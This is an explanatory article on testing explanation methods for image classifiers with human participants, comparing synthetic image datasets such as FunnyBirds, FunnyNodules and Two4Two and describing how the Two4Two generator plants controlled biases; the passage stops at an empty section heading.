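# Controlled synthetic image datasets for testing explanations of image classifiers with people

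## Why photographs make explanations hard to test with people

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "horse", to a picture. Today's classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. During training, the network adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its labels agree with those that people have given to thousands of example images. The trained model may be accurate, but even its developers cannot tell from these numbers what it relies on in a picture. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed many methods that generate explanations of a classifier's answers. Testing such a method with people means checking whether its explanations help them learn what the model relies on.

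Before a classifier gives a probability, it computes a raw score called the logit. In a model with two classes, the sign of the logit decides the class, and a value far from zero means a confident answer. The model relies on a feature, such as the colour of an animal's coat, to the extent that changing the feature changes the logit. Some of these features are ones the designers intended the model to use. Others are learned biases, which are regularities in the training images that help the network predict the label but don't define it. If nearly all the wolves in a training set stand in snow, the network may learn to use snow as a sign of a wolf, and may then mislabel a husky in snow.

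People can discover some biases without an explanation method. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) give the example of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which ordinary users found favoured white people over people of colour. An explanation method therefore has to offer people more than they would learn from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

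Schüßler's 2025 dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, describes how the four kinds of explanation discussed below work. (His papers spell his name Schuessler.) One of these, the saliency map, highlights the regions of an image that supposedly mattered for the prediction. Some methods compute how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel, while others hide parts of the image and record how the prediction changes.

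A concept-based explanation groups a network's internal activations into patterns and shows example images for each pattern, with the matching regions marked. For instance, a pattern that responds to stripes might contribute to the answer "zebra". When an algorithm finds the patterns by itself, people may not recognise anything meaningful in them.

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the picture altered just enough to change the model's score, so that the viewer can compare the two and see what differs. Example-based explanations, the simplest kind, show ordinary images with the model's right and wrong answers and leave the viewer to draw conclusions. They work with any model because they don't require access to the network's interior, but somebody has to choose which images to show.

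### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways to evaluate an explanation. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher measures whether their diagnoses improve. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output for a given input. Lay people are cheaper to hire than specialists, and there are more of them. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a measurable property as a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as how closely the area highlighted by a saliency map matches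 the object that ought to matter.

Choosing between real and simplified tasks is largely a choice between external and internal validity. Internal validity is the extent to which an experimenter can attribute a result to the conditions under test alone. External validity is the extent to which the result carries over to other settings. A study in a hospital ward has high external validity but low internal validity, because many other things happening there could affect the outcome.

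Computed metrics are quick and repeatable, and they can rule out a method whose maps have little to do with the network, but they cannot show that anyone understands the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that claiming progress because an explanation has become sparser (that is, uses fewer elements) assumes someone has already shown, with people, that sparseness helps. Even a saliency map with a perfect score can leave out information the viewer needs. If it correctly highlights an animal's flank, the viewer still does not know whether the network responded to the flank's colour or its shape. Schüßler cites work by Kim and colleagues that found only a weak link between computed metrics and how well participants understood a model.

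Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. Until someone confirms that the receiver understood it, the sender has shown only that it was sent. Their search of the Scopus database returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had carried one out, which is 0.7% of the total.

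That figure is probably too low, since the search missed any paper whose abstract described its participants in words other than the search terms. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five included users. But they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. Of the 128 papers they found with user tests, 13 gave no number of participants, and many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable.

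### A test with cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful test, which shows the problems photographs cause even in a well-designed study. They further trained VGG16, a well-known image-recognition network, on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object. They did not maximize its accuracy because they wanted participants to see the model's limitations as well as its strengths.

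Sixty-four people with a technical background took part online. Each saw 14 photographs that were not in the model's training set, seven for the label "cat" and seven for "horse". Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar ones from the training set, with the model's result for each: six in which it had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had wrongly reported one. Participants listed features the system seemed sensitive to, then predicted whether it would detect the animal in the new photograph, a task known as forward prediction. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 pence.

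Half of the participants also saw a saliency map next to each of the 12 examples. Independently, half saw the model's scores. Nobody saw a map for the photograph whose outcome they had to predict, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the network's output score back through the layers to the individual pixels.

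Participants predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly with maps and 55.1% without them, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The scores had no significant effect, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people felt. Accuracy varied far more with the type of photograph. Participants were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the model had correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, possibly for the group with maps alone.) Participants expected the model to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

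Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about the separate types, because they had not fully balanced the order of the tasks and had included no photographs in which the model correctly reported that the animal was absent. The lack of such photographs also affects how to interpret the overall scores. The model reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so a participant who answered "detected" every time would have scored 71%, which is higher than either group's average.

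A better-balanced set of photographs would cure that particular problem. Three others come with the photographs themselves.

### Participants already know the subject

Participants in such a study can all tell a cat from a horse, and most have some idea of how a machine should do it, but those ideas differ from person to person. When Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the written answers, they needed a category for equipment such as leashes and saddles. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), two of whom had worked on that study, report in *Two4Two* that some participants began to reason about specific horse-riding equipment, a sign that they knew more about the subject than others.

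A rider who names the saddle may have learned from the saliency maps that the network responds to saddles, or she may have assumed it before seeing any maps. The researcher wants to count only the first case but can't tell the two apart from her answer. Schuessler and colleagues call prior knowledge a confounding factor for this reason. The term is slightly too strong for a study that assigns people to conditions at random, since this should spread riders roughly evenly across the groups. But with only 16 people per group, the numbers can still differ considerably by chance. Random assignment also doesn't remove the correct guesses that people would have made without any explanation, which leave less room for an explanation to improve their answers.

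When a photograph obviously shows a cat, people tend to expect the model to label it "cat", and Schüßler notes that adding an explanation can reinforce this expectation. This may partly explain why participants in the 2020 study trusted the model much more often than was warranted.

Photographs of faces raise the same problem as photographs of animals. Schüßler later ran a study of counterfactual explanations with CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and found that what participants already knew about human faces influenced their reasoning. The paper did not pass peer review, and he and his colleagues moved the work to synthetic images.

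### Features come in bundles

To test whether people notice that a model uses the background, a researcher has to change only the background. Photographs rarely allow this. In one example from the paper by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the saliency map for a picture of a train highlights the lines beneath the carriages, so the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. In another picture, the network wrongly reports a train and the map highlights some edges that look like rails, which fits the same guess. They rightly offer this only as a possible interpretation. A proper check would need a second version of the first photograph, with the same train in the same light but no rails.

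The problem is worse across a whole dataset, because features that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. Saddles tend to appear with riders, and riders with fences and paddocks. A network could rely on any of these features, or a mixture, and be about equally accurate. A participant who says the network uses the rider when it uses the saddle is wrong about the model, but nearly all the predictions she bases on that belief will be correct.

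Some features occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a horse's coat, and others, such as contrast or lighting, have no particular location in the image. This matters for saliency maps, which can only highlight locations. In the 2020 study, the maps clearly changed what people paid attention to. When participants had the maps in front of them, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or outline, compared with 54.6% without the maps. For the horses, people without maps also mentioned colour and background more often.

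### Nobody has the answer key

It is impossible to say whether that change was an improvement, because Alqaraawi and colleagues had no independent record of what the network used. The maps guided people correctly if the network used legs and outlines, but misled them if it relied on the colour of the grass. The researchers could therefore report that the answers differed between the groups, but could not mark them as right or wrong.

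Forward prediction avoids this problem, which helps to explain its appeal, because the researcher can get the correct answer by running the model on the new photograph. But the score is hard to interpret. Looking back on the study, Schüßler observes that forward prediction tests two abilities together, since participants have to know both which features are relevant and how the model combines them. Researchers cannot tell from a result of 60.7% which ability participants lack. Asking participants directly which features the model uses, a task called bias discovery, would separate the two, but researchers can only score the answers if they already know which features the model uses.

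Researchers cannot simply take the correct answers from another explanation method, such as a second type of saliency map, because that method may also be wrong. Schüßler reviews evidence that some methods for computing saliency maps partly ignore the network's parameters, so a map can look plausible and still misrepresent the model. Altering the photographs, for instance by stamping a watermark on every picture of one class, solves only part of the problem. The researcher can then test whether people find the watermark, but she still doesn't know whether the model uses anything else in the picture. If a participant says the model also relies on the background, she cannot tell whether that is a mistake.

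### Expert images do not solve the problem cheaply

Medical scans are poorly suited to testing explanations with lay participants. They may reduce the problem of prior knowledge, since few people have views on how a model should read a chest X-ray. But participants who can't tell a rib from a shadow are also unable to say which of them the model relies on. Schuessler and colleagues point out that such images are meaningful only to experts, whom researchers often have no realistic chance of recruiting.

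Researchers who recruit experts usually get few of them. Suh and colleagues found a number of papers with only two or three, and doubt that such small groups can support general claims. The cat-and-horse study supports this doubt, since it needed 64 participants to make a difference of less than six percentage points barely detectable. A study of the same size with radiologists would cost far more, and their years of training in what to look for would give them stronger prior knowledge, which using scans was supposed to remove. The features of a scan are also no easier to vary one at a time than those of a horse, and it is just as uncertain what a classifier trained on scans has learned.

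Testing whether an explanation helps doctors diagnose requires doctors. Lay participants are enough to answer the more basic question of whether a type of explanation lets people discover what a model bases its predictions on, provided that the images are equally unfamiliar to all of them and the researcher controls what each image contains. Schuessler and colleagues concluded that they would have to make such images themselves, so they built Two4Two, a program that renders abstract animals from a few numerical settings.

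## Choosing an image source: pasted, rendered or simulated medical images

Other researchers had already published sets of controlled images when Schuessler and colleagues started work on Two4Two, and more have appeared since. Using one of these sets would save a good deal of work. But nearly all of them are meant for computed metrics, so a researcher has to check whether they would also work with participants.

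### What a study with people needs from its images

An attribute of a synthetic image is a property the researcher sets, usually as a number, such as the colour of an animal. She must be able to change each attribute without changing the others. Otherwise she cannot plant a bias (deliberately correlate an attribute with the class in the training images) or check afterwards whether the network learned it.

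The images should allow more than one bias. Sixt and colleagues observe that earlier bias-discovery studies mostly used datasets with a single, simple bias, such as a background or a watermark. A participant who names the watermark has finished the task, and the researcher can't tell whether they discovered it or guessed. If the images have several attributes and the model uses only some of them, the researcher can also count how often participants name one that the model ignores.

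Participants should be able to learn the classes within a few minutes, and they should not arrive with beliefs about how a machine ought to tell them apart. These requirements are hard to combine because people tend to have the most beliefs about the classes they know best, so the classes have to be new to participants but easy to learn.

The task also has to be hard enough that some people miss the bias when they see only the pictures and the model's answers. Otherwise, no explanation can improve the result. Sixt and colleagues also wanted to challenge the explanation methods, so they looked for attributes that occupy the same pixels, such as colour and shape, and others that depend on how distant parts of the picture relate to each other. Overlapping attributes are a problem for saliency maps, which show only locations, and a method that examines an image patch by patch cannot show where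 the legs are relative to the spine.

Finally, a network must be able to learn the classes from the images. This is usually the easiest condition to meet, because a program can generate as many images as training requires. Schuessler and colleagues report that their images are simple enough to train a network on with free online computing services.

### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by cutting objects out of one collection of photographs and pasting them into scenes from another. Ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, appear in each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images per pairing. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%,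 about chance level, while the scene network still reached 95.5%. A saliency method should therefore assign more importance to the dog in the object network than in the scene network, and one of their metrics measures this difference in importance.

Yang and Kim also varied the strength of a planted bias by putting dogs in every bamboo forest picture and in the pictures of zero to nine other scene classes. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut the network's accuracy on these forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. They describe a general decline in the dog's importance as dogs become more common, but their figures look more like a single step, with the loss staying between 14 and 21 percentage points when up to six scene classes have dogs and nearly disappearing from seven onwards. At least in this experiment, the strength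 of the planted correlation was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it, which is a good reason to measure that reliance in the trained model.

A dog pasted among bamboo stems can appear to hover at an odd size. This does not matter for a program that computes scores, but Sixt and colleagues argue that it matters for participants, because the pictures look artificial and make people suspect the background. Someone who sees a dog in a bamboo forest, then in a bedroom and then in a corn field will soon notice that each picture combines two pieces. If the researcher asks what the model uses besides the dog, the scene is the only obvious candidate. The participant can name it without understanding the explanation, so a correct answer is no evidence that the explanation helped. It is also hard to add a second bias when only the object and the scene can vary.

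This objection is an untested judgement about how people would react. Yang and Kim did not test BAM with people either. They offer their metrics as a cheap check to run before an expensive study with participants.

### Rendered scenes and questions

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered whole scenes instead of pasting pieces together. Each of their 10,000 images shows three to ten simple solids on a grey surface. The solids come in three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. The network answers questions about the picture, such as what colour the small cube is. For each of about 140,000 questions, a mask marks the pixels of the objects that matter for the answer. One metric measures the share of a saliency map's total relevance that falls on these objects, and another measures whether the map's highest-ranked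 pixels fall on them.

This tests whether a map marks the right object, provided that the network uses that object. To support this assumption, Arras and colleagues gave every image the same plain background, which contains no clue to the answer. That suits their purpose, but a bias-discovery study needs such clues, and Schuessler and colleagues note that the dataset is not intended for adding misleading correlations. The masks also cannot show which property of an object mattered, since a question about a cube's colour has the same mask as a question about its material.

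Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods using only computed metrics. Others have shown people closely related pictures. The *CLEVR-X* dataset (2022) adds written explanations to such scenes, and its user study only confirmed that these explanations were complete and relevant. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice what a model cannot do. They used 128 questions, half about CLEVR-X scenes and half about photographs. For half of each set, the models received a grey version of the picture, but the participants always saw it in colour. Eighty people saw only the models' answers, and another 80 also read the models' written explanations. All 160 rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials.

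The explanations did not help people detect the missing colour information. They generally made the system seem more competent, whether or not it was working properly. The study shows that lay people can judge rendered scenes of this kind. It also shows another way to obtain an answer key. Sieker and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey, so they knew that the missing colour caused the errors. This method works for testing whether people notice a missing ability, but it does not show which features an undamaged model relies on.

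### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, came closer to what a human study needs. They render invented birds by adding a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail to a neutral body. With four beaks, three kinds of eyes, six of wings, four of feet and nine tails, there are 2,592 possible combinations. They picked 50 of these at random to serve as species. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary between pictures.

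Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same picture again without the beak. Hesse and colleagues call such a change an intervention and use it to measure how much each part matters to the model:

importance of a part = logit with the part − logit without it

If the logit for the correct species falls from 8 to 3 when the beak is removed, the beak's importance is 5. Removing the beak from a photograph would mean painting over it, and the network might react to the painted patch because its training images contained none. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. For these birds, every species that fits the remaining parts counts as correct.

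The measured importances then serve as the standard for judging the explanations. One metric calculates how well the explanation's ranking of the parts agrees with their ranking by measured importance. Other metrics test the explanation by changing the image. If the program removes all the parts the explanation treats as unimportant, the model should still name the same species, and if it removes the important ones, the answer should change. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show how important each one was.

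Removing one part at a time treats the parts as if the model processed them separately, a weakness Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If the beak and the tail were each enough to identify a species, removing either one would change little, and both would look unimportant.

Hesse and colleagues tested none of the explanations with people. One human expert classified the test images with 97.4% accuracy, which shows that the task is solvable but not that a lay person could learn it quickly. Hesse and colleagues accept that studies with people come closest to the real purpose of explanations, but they object to the cost and to human biases. They also point out, correctly, that people cannot judge directly whether an explanation is true of a complex model. A bias-discovery study does not require participants to make that judgement, because they only say what they think the model uses, and the researcher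 compares their answers with the measured importances.

Fifty species are too many for a short online session. A researcher could keep two and make a certain tail more common in one. Participants would still have some ideas about how birds differ, and the parts would still be in separate places, so a saliency map that highlights the tail would almost reveal the answer.

### Simulated lung nodules

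*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical images, using a program that draws abstract grey shapes modelled on lung nodules, which radiologists assess for signs of cancer. Each shape has six attributes. Five range from 1 to 5: roundness, size, brightness, edge sharpness and spiculation (spikes protruding from the edge). The sixth, an internal structure, is either present or absent. A rule turns these values into a score from 1 to 5, which the network learns to predict. Researchers can replace this rule with their own.

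Most of these attributes vary by degree, so Gallée and colleagues can change one step by step while keeping the others and the random noise constant. When they raised spiculation from its lowest to its highest value, the score predicted by one model rose by 1.63 points on average, compared with 1.4 under the rule. They also made an oval outline raise the score of a nodule without internal structure but lower the score of a nodule that has one. The models they tested reproduced this relationship only for nodules without internal structure. Yet after training on 1,800 images, all five models came within one point of the correct score for at least 95% of the test images. Because a model can meet this standard, which is lenient on a five-point scale, without learning the whole rule, a researcher cannot use the rule behind the labels as the answer key for participants.

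Gallée and colleagues evaluated only models, not how well people understood them. In some respects their images would suit lay participants well, because few people already have views on how to grade a grey blob, and because its size, outline and brightness largely occupy the same pixels. A five-level score that depends on six attributes would be hard to learn in minutes, but a researcher could write a simpler rule with two classes and then make another attribute more common in one of them.

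### Synthetic benchmarks since 2025

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth, which can be the features that determine the correct label or the features that actually influence the model's prediction, including ones it should not use. An earlier dataset shows how the two can differ. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) uses images of circles, squares and crosses, and in one version the label is a weighted sum of how many of each appear. The paper treats the weights as the correct explanation, on the grounds that a network that estimates the sum correctly must have learned them. This follows only if no other rule would do about as well on the same images.

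The 2026 framework measures the model itself, using the interventions from FunnyBirds. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which makes some species identical, so only 47 of the 50 remain. They also extend the method to time series and tables, and compare nine explanation methods without involving people. The silhouettes are less suitable than the original birds for a study with people because they lack colour as an attribute.

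Two other benchmarks have similar limits. The dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) consists of geometric figures on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so only the figure can reveal the class. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) test explanations in the form of logical rules on a synthetic set with three classes and 16 visual concepts. They acknowledge that they did not isolate these concepts from possible background shortcuts, and they leave user studies to future work.

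A researcher could also use an image-generating model to make realistic pictures. *SUB* (2025) is a benchmark of 38,400 such pictures, each showing a bird with one attribute that its species does not normally have. People's only role in building it was to inspect the images. They checked 40 pictures per attribute to see whether the change had worked and whether the bird had otherwise changed too much. The researchers dropped attributes that appeared correctly in fewer than 90% of cases, and removed further pairings of bird and attribute in which too much else had changed. A program that renders images from numbers largely removes the need for this inspection, because it changes only the value the researcher has altered.

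Most of these datasets have never been shown to lay participants, so the entries below on learning, prior beliefs and difficulty are estimates based on how the images are made.

| | BAM | CLEVR-XAI | FunnyBirds | FunnyNodules | Bird silhouettes | Two4Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Yang and Kim | Arras and colleagues | Hesse and colleagues | Gallée and colleagues | Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti | Schuessler and colleagues |
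| Separately adjustable attributes | Object and scene | Properties of each solid | Five parts, background, light, viewpoint | Six properties of the nodule | Shapes of the parts | Legs, colours, block shape, posture and others |
| Room for several biases | Very little | Not intended | Yes, after changes | Yes, after changes | Limited without colour | Yes |
| Classes learnable in minutes | Yes | No fixed classes | Two species perhaps, not 50 | With a simpler rule | Two species perhaps, not 47 | Yes |
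| Prior beliefs | Strong | Few | Some | Few among lay people | Some | Few |
| Difficulty of finding a bias | Too low | No bias to find | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Networks can learn it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations tested with people | No | No, but with related scenes | No | No | No | Yes |

### Why datasets made for metrics often fail with people

Many synthetic datasets exist for computed metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists 50 works that compare explanations with a synthetic ground truth. But the features that make a dataset good for this purpose often make it unsuitable for studies with participants.

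When a dataset is built for a metric, its designers remove every clue outside the intended object so that the correct answer is beyond doubt. Participants who know the task then also know the answer. If a network is trained to recognise triangles and nothing else in the picture is informative, people can tell that it uses the triangle before they see any explanation. A study with people therefore needs at least one clue that helps the network classify the images but isn't part of the class definitions.

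Many metrics also score only the location of highlighted pixels. Participants have to name the property that mattered, such as colour or shape, so researchers can't mark their answers using a dataset that records only regions.

Computed metrics can use far more images than a person would look at. Arras and colleagues can average results over 140,000 questions. Sixt and colleagues settled on 50 images per explanation after finding in pilot studies that participants' attention was limited. A study with people therefore can't rely on patterns that emerge only over thousands of images.

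People also react to details that a trained network ignores. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts, but dropped both because the networks learned to disregard them and the scores hardly changed. Participants might well have taken an unusual texture for a clue. A researcher who adapts such a dataset for a study with people would therefore need to run a pilot, even if the images have worked well for metrics.

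Using a dataset built for studies with people to score saliency maps is easier than the reverse. The Two4Two program also produces masks showing which pixels belong to the animal, so researchers could score saliency maps against them, although Schuessler and colleagues left this to future work.

### Choosing by research question

A researcher who only wants to know whether a saliency map marks the right object can use CLEVR-XAI without participants. FunnyBirds is better for checking whether an explanation ranks an object's parts as the model does, and FunnyNodules for checking whether a model has learned a diagnostic rule. If people have to discover what a model relies on, the images should show two new but easily learned classes and have several overlapping attributes that the researcher can bias separately. Two4Two meets these conditions, and a simplified FunnyNodules might. Two4Two's successor,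 Blockies, offers a synthetic diagnosis task for studying whether people follow an AI's wrong advice.

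## Building the generator and planting a bias

Every Two4Two picture shows one animal made of eight blocks. Four blocks in a row form the spine. At each end of the spine, one leg block sits above it and another below. One pair of legs stays stretched out past the end of the spine, while the other pair can slide along the spine. If the movable legs slide inwards, the end of the spine sticks out between them like a head, and the animal is a Peeky; if they slide outwards, it is a Stretchy.

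Sixt and colleagues took three of the requirements described earlier as design goals: classes that people can learn within minutes, room for several biases that are hard to find, and a challenge to existing explanation methods. Because the anatomy is simple, a few example pictures are enough to teach people the difference between the classes. The many adjustable attributes make room for several hard-to-find biases.

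Because of the third goal, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so saliency maps cannot separate them, and the class depends on where the legs are relative to the spine. The legs' position is hard to explain with classifiers that examine small patches separately and then add up the evidence, because a patch that contains only a leg block looks much the same in both classes. Only a patch large enough to include the end of the spine would show the difference. Colour and block shape are visible in almost any patch of the animal, so an explanation based on small patches could reveal the planted biases but miss the attribute that defines the classes. Sixt and colleagues argue that both difficulties are common in real images. For example, race and gender affect overlapping regions of a face, and recognising a body's pose requires comparing distant parts.

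### The attributes and their ranges

The program describes each picture with ten numbers. The table lists the settings from the 2022 study, with angles converted to degrees. A truncated normal distribution is a bell curve cut off at the ends of the range, and SD is its standard deviation before the cut.

| Attribute | Range | Distribution | Relation to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 0 to 1 | Uniform, with an overlap between the classes | Defines the class |
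| Animal colour | 0 to 1 (red to blue) | Depends on class and legs' position | Predictive bias |
| Block shape | 0 to 1 (cube to sphere) | Depends on legs' position | Non-predictive bias |
| Background colour | 0.05 to 0.95 (red to blue) | Uniform | None |
| Position X | −0.8 to 0 | Uniform | None |
| Position Y | −0.8 to 0 | Uniform | None |
| Yaw (turning) | 0° to 360° | Uniform | None |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | −30° to 30° | Truncated normal, SD 22.5° | None |
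| Roll (tipping sideways) | −45° to 45° | Truncated normal, SD 1.35° | None |
| Bending of the spine | −18° to 18° | Truncated normal, SD 9° | None |

Reporting only the range of each attribute does not fully describe the dataset, because the range can give a false idea of how much the attribute varies. Roll has a wider range than pitch, but nearly all the animals roll by less than 3°, while many pitch by 20° or more.

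The distributions also determine which images a network can classify accurately. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) extended the Two4Two program to create Blockies, in which a set of symptoms defines the class instead of a single attribute. Johnson's network classified 90.43% of test images correctly when their poses came from the same distributions as the training images, but only 69.37% when pitch, yaw and roll varied more widely. Johnson widened the poses on purpose, but a researcher can create a similar mismatch by accident if they render the images for participants with different settings from the training images.

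### From numbers to pictures

To make a picture, a part of the program called the sampler first draws a value for each attribute. The program then passes the values to Blender, a free 3D graphics package, which builds and renders the scene. Blender also produces a segmentation mask, which marks the animal's pixels.

The guide to an early version, *two4two Image Dataset Generator*, recommends rendering in batches of about 50 images, because Blender slows down with much larger batches and spends too much time starting up with much smaller ones. Several batches can run in parallel. The example dataset for that version contains 300,000 images, and a file in each folder records the values used to generate each image. A researcher can use these records to select images by colour, render the same dataset again, or produce a second version of an image with only one attribute changed.

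It helps to check that the attributes are visible in the finished images. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network, on a version of the dataset without biases, to estimate each attribute's value from the picture. They needed the network to analyse their counterfactual explanations, but its small errors also show that the attributes can be recovered from the pictures.

### Why some animals could belong to either class

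If the legs always revealed the class, a network could reach perfect accuracy from the legs alone. It might still learn a planted bias, but the bias would add little to its performance. Schuessler and colleagues therefore drew the legs' position from slightly overlapping distributions. In the 2022 dataset, Peekies have position values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so the two classes are equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52. At exactly 0.5, the legs are level with the last block of the spine, and a Peeky and a Stretchy with the same colours and pose look identical.

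The ranges make it possible to calculate how much a network could gain from a second attribute. Sixt and colleagues do not report this calculation, which assumes that each class is spread evenly over its range. Each range is 0.52 wide, and 0.04 of it lies in the ambiguous band:

ambiguous images = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 7.7%

A network that knows only the legs' position can do no better than guess on these images, so it will get half of them wrong:

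highest accuracy from legs alone = 100% − 7.7% / 2 ≈ 96.2%

For a band of width w centred on 0.5, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1 / (1 + w). Widening the band to 0.2 would lower the ceiling to 83.3% and make a third of the images ambiguous. The network could then gain much more accuracy by using the planted bias, but participants would see many animals they could not classify, and some might conclude that they had misunderstood the task.

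The network in the 2022 study reached a test accuracy of 96.7%, about half a percentage point above the calculated ceiling. If it made no mistakes on the clear images, it classified about 57% of the ambiguous ones correctly. This would fit a network that had learned to rely partly on colour.

But it is weak evidence. With 1,000 test images, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, so a network that used only the legs could easily score 96.7% by luck. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, and luck would be a poor explanation. The ceiling also depends on how the program draws the legs' position. If it drew positions evenly from 0 to 1 and only then assigned a class, 4% of the images would be ambiguous and the ceiling would be 98%. The description by Schuessler and colleagues fits the first procedure better, but neither calculation can replace directly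 measuring what the network uses.

In practice, a network may fall short of the ceiling because it also misjudges legs just outside the band. The network that Sixt and colleagues trained to estimate attributes had a mean squared error of 0.00089 for the legs' position, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.03. That is more than half the width of the band, and can make a clear Peeky at 0.47 look like an ambiguous animal at 0.50. If the classifier estimates the legs' position no more precisely, colour would help it with more images than the 7.7% calculated above.

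### A bias that adds information and one that does not

Sixt and colleagues planted two biases in the 2022 dataset. Both link an attribute to the class, but only colour helps a network that already knows the legs' position. The sampling works roughly as follows:

```
class:   Peeky or Stretchy
legs:    0 to 0.52 for a Peeky, 0.48 to 1 for a Stretchy
shape:   mostly cubic if legs are below 0.45
         mostly round if legs are above 0.55
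         any shape, equally likely, in between
colour:  if legs are between 0.48 and 0.52,
         more often blue for a Peeky, more often red for a Stretchy
         further out, gradually closer to any colour being equally likely
others:  same distribution for both classes
```

The shape depends only on the legs' position, while the colour also depends on the class. Suppose an animal's legs are at exactly 0.5, so that it is equally likely to be a Peeky or a Stretchy. Learning that its blocks are round leaves the odds unchanged, because all shapes are equally common at this position in both classes. Learning that it is red makes a Stretchy more likely. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given":

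shape: P(class | legs, shape) = P(class | legs)

colour: P(class | legs, colour) ≠ P(class | legs) inside the ambiguous band

The first line describes a non-predictive bias and the second a predictive one. Outside the band, the legs already determine the class, so colour cannot add any information there either.

The terms can be misleading, because someone could ignore the legs and still predict the class quite well from the shape. About 87% of the images in each class have legs in the range where shape follows the class (0.45 / 0.52, on the same assumption as before). The colour bias is strongest in the narrow middle band and weakens outside it, so colour is more useful to the network but harder for a person to notice.

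The trained model relied on shape to some extent, probably because it had to estimate the legs' position from the picture. Calling shape "non-predictive" assumes that this position is known exactly. If an animal's pose makes the legs hard to see, round blocks are a useful sign of a Stretchy. Small errors near the band would not create an incentive to use shape, since every shape is equally likely from 0.45 to 0.55, but larger errors would. Sixt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

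The program also allows more complicated biases. Schuessler and colleagues describe one in which colour predicts the class only if the animal has turned by more than a certain amount. This would be a hard test for an explanation method because a participant would have to notice both attributes and how they combine.

### Writing a biased sampler

The Two4Two Python library includes a basic sampler with a rule for each attribute. To plant a bias, a researcher writes a new sampler that keeps the standard rules but replaces the one for the attribute to be biased. The new rule can specify different values for each class.

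Both Two4Two papers print the same short code example, which biases the yaw angle. It gives Peekies angles from −45° to 0° and Stretchies angles from 0° to 45°. The comment above the code reverses the signs, with positive angles for Peekies. The code determines the images, and the caption agrees with it, so a dataset description based on the comment would report the bias backwards.

Two further features make the example unsuitable for a study without changes. First, the angles of the two classes do not overlap, so the sign of the angle reveals the class in every image and a network could ignore the legs altogether. In a study, the distributions should usually overlap, as the colours do in the 2022 dataset.

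The second problem is that the printed Python code draws only one random angle per class, when the researcher creates the sampler, and passes these two fixed numbers to the library. All the Peekies from that sampler would then have one yaw, and all the Stretchies another. A sampler for a real dataset needs a rule that draws a new angle for each image. A plot of the saved values makes this kind of mistake obvious, though it is easy to miss in a few test pictures.

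Schüßler notes in his dissertation that the example is only an illustration and differs from the sampler used in the study. A researcher repeating the study would do better to start from the datasets that Sixt and colleagues published, one with the biases and one without.

### What can go wrong

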